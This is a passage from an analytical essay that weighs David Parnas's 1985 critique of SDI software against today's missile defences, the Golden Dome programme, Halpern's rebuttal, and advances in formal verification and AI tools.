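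Most of the public evidence on the later and larger attacks comes from the people who build the defences. Collins told Congress that the United States, Israel and their partners had "defeated" Iran's attacks in 2024, June 2025 and March 2026, saving thousands of lives. That may well be right, but his statement contains no interception rates. DOT&E agreed that THAAD and the Aegis ships had shown they could stop Iranian missiles. It was more guarded about Patriot because it had no access to the Army's data.

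Even with these gaps, the record goes against Parnas's more sweeping claims about missile-defence software. Large programs have tracked dozens of missiles at once in a real war and helped to destroy many of them. They have also been tested by use in combat, which he said SDI software would not be. After the fighting in the Red Sea and the defence of Israel, engineers studied the combat data and sent 15 rapid software updates to Navy ships. THAAD crews received several more. This is the repair by trial and error that Parnas described in 1985, and it works because days or months pass between raids.

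Some of this experience applies to the software that runs the whole battle. The Missile Defense Agency's command program, C2BMC, combines data from many sensors, and in the Middle East it allowed Aegis, THAAD and Israeli systems to engage missiles beyond the range of their own radars. It also passed the radar data to GMD in the simulated intercept of June 2025. So part of the software for defending the United States, unlike any SDI design, has been used in several wars.

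### Proven in one war, adapted for the next

In 2010 the US government said it would deploy defences that were both "proven" and "adaptable". Slayton, who cites Parnas, called this a contradiction. Testing and use give people confidence in software under particular conditions, and adapting it to new conditions reduces that confidence. In 2007, for example, the computers on six F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their way from Hawaii towards Japan. The pilots followed their refuelling tankers home in good weather. Engineers corrected the fault within 48 hours, but a fault in a missile defence during an attack would have to be corrected within minutes.

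Patriot had hit all six of its test targets before the 1991 Gulf War. In the war, Iraq's Scuds broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere and flew in corkscrews, which no test target had done. In 2003 an improved Patriot did much better against missiles but shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three people. A Pentagon task force found that the software identified friendly aircraft poorly and that the Army had trained crews to trust it.

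Slayton's argument is too strong if it means that every adaptation makes a defence untried again. Since she wrote, the United States has moved THAAD and Aegis into a new theatre, linked them to Israeli systems and used them against some of the largest missile raids in history, and they did not collapse. She also allowed that the improved Patriot might be "truly proven against a particular set of targets". A more careful version of her point is that the more the new conditions differ from the old, the less confidence a defence deserves. DOT&E seems to share this view, since it wants the Missile Defense Agency to test THAAD's wartime software updates properly even though they came from combat.

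A nuclear attack on the United States would be very different from anything these systems have faced. Intercontinental warheads travel at more than 7 kilometres per second, over twice the speed of the missiles fired at Israel. GMD has to intercept them in space, where a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. Patriot and Iron Dome work inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away light decoys. An attacker could also set off a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to blind the radars. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide that some of GMD's tracking radars could not penetrate.

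SM-3 is a partial exception, since it also hits its targets above the atmosphere. In November 2020 one destroyed an intercontinental-range target in a test, under highly favourable conditions. Israel's defenders could let ten warheads through, study what went wrong and do better next time, but ten nuclear warheads could destroy ten cities.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". That includes Russia and China, so the order came closer to Reagan's goal than anything since SDI. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, the director of the programme, Golden Dome, narrowed its first task to defending against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation" attacks, which aim to kill a country's leaders by surprise. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend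 Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein wants to link existing systems for these purposes by 2028 and add newer technology by 2035. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

Plans for interceptors in orbit have also returned, more than 30 years after the end of Brilliant Pebbles. Twelve companies are competing to develop the interceptors and have passed the first of four stages, which involved designs and tests of components. They do not have to show that their interceptors work with the rest of Golden Dome until the last stage.

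By late August 2026 the programme had held two large live-fire tests, one of them in June at White Sands in New Mexico. Their main purpose was to check the command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The early tests of GMD concentrated instead on whether an interceptor could hit its target. After the June test Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said that a directed-energy system had autonomously found, targeted and destroyed every incoming threat, The Debrief reported. The targets he named were drones and cruise missiles, which are much slower than ballistic missiles and do not release decoys in space.

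According to Aerospace America's *Guetlein* (2026), Guetlein was pleased with the results but said the White Sands test was "a fraction" of what his office had to do by 2028. He said the tests had shown that the system would work "against the threats as they are currently designed", whereas Parnas was worried about threats that the enemy has not yet revealed.

### Who decides what to shoot

Under the plan Guetlein described in September, people can approve every decision in peacetime, and the software can take over more and more of them once the threat accelerates. This is reasonable because nobody could choose targets one by one among hundreds of missiles in the few minutes while their engines burn. But commanders would then rely on the software most in a kind of attack it had never been used against. They would also have to agree to this beforehand, the decision Parnas thought nobody could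 ever have good grounds to make.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support Golden Dome, argue in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that the government has paid for sensors and interceptors but "has not yet bought the decision", meaning the rules and software that decide which interceptor to fire at which missile. They ask who will judge that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change.

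Their claim about purchases may be too strong. Guetlein told the Senate in April that 11 companies were already developing the command system, and the summer's tests included links between sensors and weapons. The design is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the work has gone. The questions about authority are harder to dismiss. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's civil-defence command as a model. It can issue automatic warnings because it wrote the rules in advance and practised them on thousands of real launches. Golden Dome can also have written rules, but it cannot practise them on thousands of real nuclear launches, and a false shot would do much more harm than a false warning.

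Most of what worried Parnas about SDI still applies to Golden Dome, though not all of it to the same degree.

| Parnas's concern in 1985 | Golden Dome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how the enemy's missiles and decoys will behave | Still true. Collins expects "unanticipated missile threats" and missiles that can manoeuvre throughout their flight |
| An attacker may destroy or jam parts of the network | Still true. DOT&E reports no rigorous, realistic test of existing defences as a whole against cyber-attack |
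| Nobody can hold a realistic test | Partly eased. The agency plans live tests at least every three months, but cannot stage a large nuclear attack |
| The war leaves no time for repairs | Still true of a nuclear attack, but not of a long conventional war |
| Computers face hard deadlines and an unknown load | Eased by faster computers. The software may still have only seconds to assign hundreds of targets |
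| Many separate programs keep changing | Probably worse. Golden Dome joins old systems from several armed services to new ones from many companies |

The biggest difference from SDI is how much the country would depend on the system working. Berkowitz told the Senate that Golden Dome would complement America's nuclear weapons, so it requires less trust than Reagan's shield would have. But making defence against a decapitation strike a priority brings back some of the original problem, even if the attack is small. Russia and China are the countries most likely to be capable of such a strike, and both have worked on countermeasures for decades. Because the strike would depend on surprise, it might also be the first time Golden Dome's software was used against their missiles.

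## Parnas's later defence, and whether better software methods answer him

In his 1985 essays Parnas wrote that his conclusions did not rest on political judgements, but eighteen months later he expressed several. Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with a Canadian peace magazine, called SDI dangerous because it would lead other countries to build more nuclear weapons. He had expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out. He kept them, but he no longer wanted any from the United States.

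Parnas also said that scientists who knew the shield Reagan had described "isn't real" kept telling him the programme was good for their laboratory or company, and that officers in the SDI office saw their job as getting more funds for it. This is one man's testimony, and it concerns motives more than software. A programme can attract people who mainly want its money and still succeed. But his account is a reason to discount insiders' assurances, which matters when outsiders cannot test the product.

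The same year, in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI"), Parnas (1987) presented his refusal as a matter of professional responsibility. Officials had told him that SDI was a way out of the arms race. He thought the programme was misleading the public and did not want to take part.

### From SDI to artificial intelligence

Parnas then turned increasingly to artificial intelligence. Parnas (1988) dismissed many celebrated AI techniques as "cut and try" methods that would not lead to trustworthy products. He returned to the subject in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, October 2017). By then the leading AI programs learned from data instead of following rules taken from human experts, but Parnas thought this changed little. He wrote that a learning program still relies on rules of thumb that usually work and may fail in unusual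 situations.

Two of Parnas's stories apply to missile defence, although he did not make the connection. In 1967 he examined a doctoral thesis about a program that seemed to understand drawings and typed questions about them. He tried the program and repeatedly found examples that made it fail. Herbert Simon, who had supervised the work, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". Another student, Robert Dupchak, built a box that beat people at a guessing game with pennies by remembering their past moves, but anyone who knew how the box worked could beat it. An enemy facing a missile defence will look for ways to make it fail and will try hard to learn how it works.

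Other parts of the article have aged badly. Parnas wrote that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, could perform "simple tasks" and that conventional programs were generally more efficient, so he underestimated what AI would be able to do. But his main objection was that nobody could tell when such a program would fail, and that can remain true even when the program becomes very capable.

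Parnas made the distinction himself when he replied to a reader's letter about the article. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that he did not share the fear that AI would make people superfluous, but was worried about programs that lacked a solid mathematical basis. In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, a talk in Montreal, Parnas (2018) said, "Fear sloppiness, not power." He told engineers that they had a duty to know when a product could not be trusted and to tell its users.

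His position has since hardened. In *Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software*, a keynote at an international software engineering conference, Parnas (2025) said that AI software "has always been, and always will be, untrustworthy". Unlike the twenty-year forecast, this claim has no time limit, so no amount of experience could prove it right. Parnas does not appear to have commented publicly on Golden Dome.

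### Three reasons for "Not at all!"

In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Denning asked Parnas whether he had been wrong, given that the United States now had defences against ballistic missiles. "Not at all!" Parnas replied. He said that these defences were not what SDI's advocates had promised, that they were unreliable even against unsophisticated rockets, and that no intercontinental missile systems had been dismantled, because nobody could trust the defences.

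Parnas's best point is about what SDI's advocates promised. According to him, they had predicted a system that would be ready in six years and would stop even new missiles designed to evade it. Nobody could have tested such a system realistically. GMD was built for a small attack, so its existence does not refute him. But the six-year figure is unfair to many of SDI's supporters. Reagan said in his 1983 speech that the task might not be finished before the end of the century, and the Eastport panel was looking to the decade after that. Parnas's answer also means that defences too different from SDI to refute him cannot prove him right either.

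His remark about reliability was too sweeping even in 2018. By Israeli accounts, Iron Dome was already stopping most of the rockets it engaged, and those are among the least sophisticated targets. He could, however, have cited the five Patriots that apparently missed a single missile over Riyadh the year before. Defences have since faced much larger attacks. Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October 2024 alone, according to Collins, and the defenders clearly destroyed many of them, whatever the exact rate. Parnas did not need to argue that existing defences were unreliable, because his claim about trust allows that a defence might work.

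The United States has in fact retired several types of intercontinental missile. It withdrew the last Titan II in 1987, the Minuteman II in the 1990s and the Peacekeeper in 2005. It had roughly 1,000 intercontinental missiles in 1985 and about 400 by the time of the interview. The cuts were due to age, cost and arms-control agreements. Parnas presumably meant that no defence had allowed the country to give up its missiles, which is true.

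Does that show distrust? Only if the United States would have scrapped its missiles had it trusted its defences, and it almost certainly would not have. However well GMD worked, 44 interceptors could not stop a Russian attack with hundreds of missiles, and they would be no use against bombers. American allies also rely on the threat of retaliation. In terms of probability, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

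P(missiles kept | defences distrusted) ÷ P(missiles kept | defences trusted),

and with defences this small both probabilities are close to 1. The missiles would still be in their silos either way.

### Could the government simply pay for better software?

Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, made a detailed case against Parnas. Mark Halpern had worked with software for about fifty years, at companies including IBM and the missile maker Lockheed, and he thought Parnas was blaming software for human habits. He argued that software is easier to test and repair than any machine because it never wears out and always produces the same outputs from the same inputs under the same conditions.

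Halpern thought programs have bugs because customers won't pay to remove them. He guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost nearly $2,000 instead of $200, and admitted that he wouldn't buy it. But he thought a government defending itself against nuclear weapons could afford the debugging. It would first build tools that rule out whole classes of common errors, then write the program. Halpern supported this by quoting a 1999 interview in which Parnas said that the biggest gains would come from using old ideas properly, rather than from new research.

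Halpern was right that money and discipline can produce much better code. His point about identical inputs mainly helps testers, who can repeat a failure until the cause is clear. But an attacker can supply inputs that nobody has tried, and every copy of a faulty program will then go wrong in the same way. Any Patriot battery that ran for 100 hours, for example, would have had the same clock error of a third of a second. In a network, identical conditions may also never recur, because messages arrive in a different order each time. Parnas had warned in 1985 that if the order of outside events is unpredictable, the order of the computer's actions is too.

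Halpern also conceded that software becomes as unreliable as it was before release whenever somebody revises it. Developers can avoid this with a word processor by no longer revising it, but a missile defence has to change whenever the enemy's weapons do.

Above all, writing correct code does not help programmers predict what an unknown attack will look like. Halpern replied that the calculations are familiar, since a coasting warhead follows a predictable path, and that decoys are expensive and hard to test, so a country such as North Korea might not have any. That is a reasonable argument about a weak enemy if American intelligence about its decoys is correct, but it would not have applied to the Soviet Union.

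Halpern accepted that nobody could run a totally realistic test of a missile defence. He thought a good chance of success, one "sufficient to deter any rational enemy", was enough. The two men were closer than their tone suggests. Parnas denied that anyone could be confident enough in the system to give up nuclear retaliation, and Halpern did not require that much confidence.

### Did the twenty-year forecast come true?

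The twenty years ended in 2005. In 2007 the journalist Scott Rosenberg reread the essays for his blog, Wordyard, quoted the forecast, and wrote, "He was right there, we can now definitively state."

One reader, Cleo Saulnier, objected that "predicting the status quo is no prediction at all," since software projects had always gone badly. Saulnier added that such a prediction might discourage people from trying, and compared Parnas to a hockey player who says that nobody can score against him and is proved right because everyone shoots into the corner. A reader called Boris replied that such predictions can be brave, like forecasting in Soviet times that the Soviet economy would stay poor.

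Boris had a point, because Parnas was contradicting well-informed people. The Eastport panel had said in 1985 that the software could be within reach in several years. Saulnier's comparison still describes what happened to SDI rather well, since nobody was pursuing that goal after 1993. GMD's trouble with single targets suggests that the full system was out of reach in 2005, but many of the obstacles had nothing to do with software. "Definitively" is too strong, because the forecast was never properly tested.

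### What the tools can do now

Parnas's 1985 claims about the tools themselves are easier to check, and many are out of date. He had seen program verification succeed only on programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* a computer-checked proof for a complete operating-system kernel, the core program that controls how all the others use the machine. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took some 20 person-years. This was a great advance, but the kernel was still only about a thousandth of the size officials had estimated for SDI.

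Mathematicians have also used computers to check long proofs. In *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013), Georges Gonthier and colleagues reported six years of work on a theorem whose human proof fills about 250 pages. AI programs can now write computer-checked proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems this way, and AI has become much better at mathematics since then.

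These proofs answer one of Parnas's objections directly, although they are about mathematics, and programs raise further difficulties. He had written that proofs are unreliable when they are large, complex and read only by their author, and he expected any proof about SDI to be like that. A computer can now check every step of a proof that no human will ever read. Parnas was right to distrust long proofs, because published ones often contain errors, but he did not foresee how good computers would become at checking them.

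He was more clearly wrong about automatic programming, which he had expected to bring no substantial change. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) estimated that there were 11 notable AI coding tools by March 2025, and progress since then has been very fast. With an engineer supervising, AI agents can now write long programs from instructions in ordinary English and translate existing ones between programming languages.

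Parnas did limit his prediction to programs with hard deadlines, which most everyday software does not have. Still, a reader of the essays in 1985 would have expected much less than this. McCarthy wrote in *Computing for SDI* that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs, and he has been closer to right about tools than Parnas.

But rewriting a program is easier than designing a new kind of system. Engineers who have a working program can look at what it does whenever they are unsure what the new one should do. Engineers building a missile defence can't do this, because no existing program has defeated a large nuclear attack.

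### Proving the right thing

Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous problem that the mathematician Andrew Wiles solved in the 1990s, takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what they wanted to prove. A theorem about a missile defence might look like this:

For every attack in the set A, the defence destroys at least 99 percent of the warheads.

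Somebody has to define A. If A includes every possible attack, the theorem is false, because an enemy can always send more warheads than there are interceptors. If A includes only the attacks that the designers have thought of, the theorem may be true and an AI may be able to prove it, but it doesn't cover any others. Parnas made this argument in 1985, and better provers do not weaken it.

A specification can also leave out things that its writers could easily have known. In the 1987 interview, Parnas recalled that the designers of Safeguard, the earlier American defence, could not say when its nuclear-tipped interceptors would explode over Canada. The software did not take the border into account. If the specification left it out too, a proof that the software matched the specification would not have revealed the problem.

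Still, AI could shrink the gap. It could invent decoys and tactics that no human planner had considered, and try them against a simulated defence millions of times. Suppose a defence faces 300 simulated attacks, drawn at random from a large collection, and never fails. Its designers can then be 95 percent confident that it would fail against fewer than 1 percent of the attacks in that collection, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With 300,000 attacks, the figure falls to 0.001 percent. More computing power can push the figure as low as anyone likes, but it applies only to attacks in the collection, and the enemy will try to choose one outside it.

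AI might also make it possible to repair software during an attack. In 1991 the Army took about two weeks to correct the Patriot clock at Dhahran. An AI agent might write such a correction in minutes, and a network could deliver it in seconds, perhaps while the later warheads were still coasting through space. Parnas assumed that this was impossible, and it no longer obviously is. But the agent would first have to work out from a few misses what had gone wrong, and commanders would have to accept an almost untested change during a nuclear attack.

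### Damaged computers and false readings

In 1985 Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer when its hardware failed, and he thought its assumptions extremely unrealistic. Chris Hawblitzel and colleagues later made progress on this problem in *IronFleet* (2015), proving the correctness of programs that run on several computers at once and keep their data consistent even if some machines crash or the network loses messages.

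Such proofs hold no matter which computers fail, but they limit how many can. One classic result is that computers exchanging unsigned messages can agree despite f faulty machines, which may behave in any way, only if there are at least 3f + 1 machines in total. A network of 100 can tolerate 33 faulty machines, but the guarantee is gone if an attacker disables or corrupts 34. Engineers can estimate how many computers will break down by accident, but that estimate doesn't cover how many an enemy will choose to attack.

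The seL4 proof had similar limits, since it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. False sensor readings are an even harder problem. Engineers cannot prove that a program will find a warhead when the data do not show where the warhead is, even if they can prove that the program will not crash whatever data it receives.

### Programs that learn from examples

One of Parnas's objections to the AI of 1985 was that there were no human experts at telling warheads from decoys. Programs that learn from data avoid this objection because they don't need an expert. They can find patterns in radar and infrared measurements that nobody could put into words, and they may be far better at this than rules written by hand.

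It does need examples, and the United States has few measurements of the decoys that Russia or China would use in a war. High accuracy on American test targets would be little evidence of accuracy on those decoys. Verification does not yet solve this problem. *Trustworthy AI*, notes by Almahasneh, Garcia and Jelínek on a lecture by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, lists among the open questions how to extend standard verification techniques to data distributions and how to use a specification of unseen data.

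An enemy may also remove the pattern. If an attacker hides a warhead inside one of ten identical balloons, and the sensors receive the same signal from each, no program can pick the right one more than one time in ten. Better AI would help only if it found some small difference that the attacker had failed to hide.

These limits matter for Golden Dome because senior officers see a key role for AI in its command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. In his Montreal talk, Parnas advised engineers to guarantee correctness with physics and mathematics, and to use collected data only to improve performance. Under this approach, a learning program could suggest which interceptor should take which target, while a simpler, proven program checked that no two interceptors would collide and that none would fire at a friendly aircraft whose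 position was known. A bad suggestion would then waste interceptors but cause neither of those accidents. But no simple program can check a learned judgement that an object is a harmless balloon, and if that judgement is wrong, the defence will let a warhead through.
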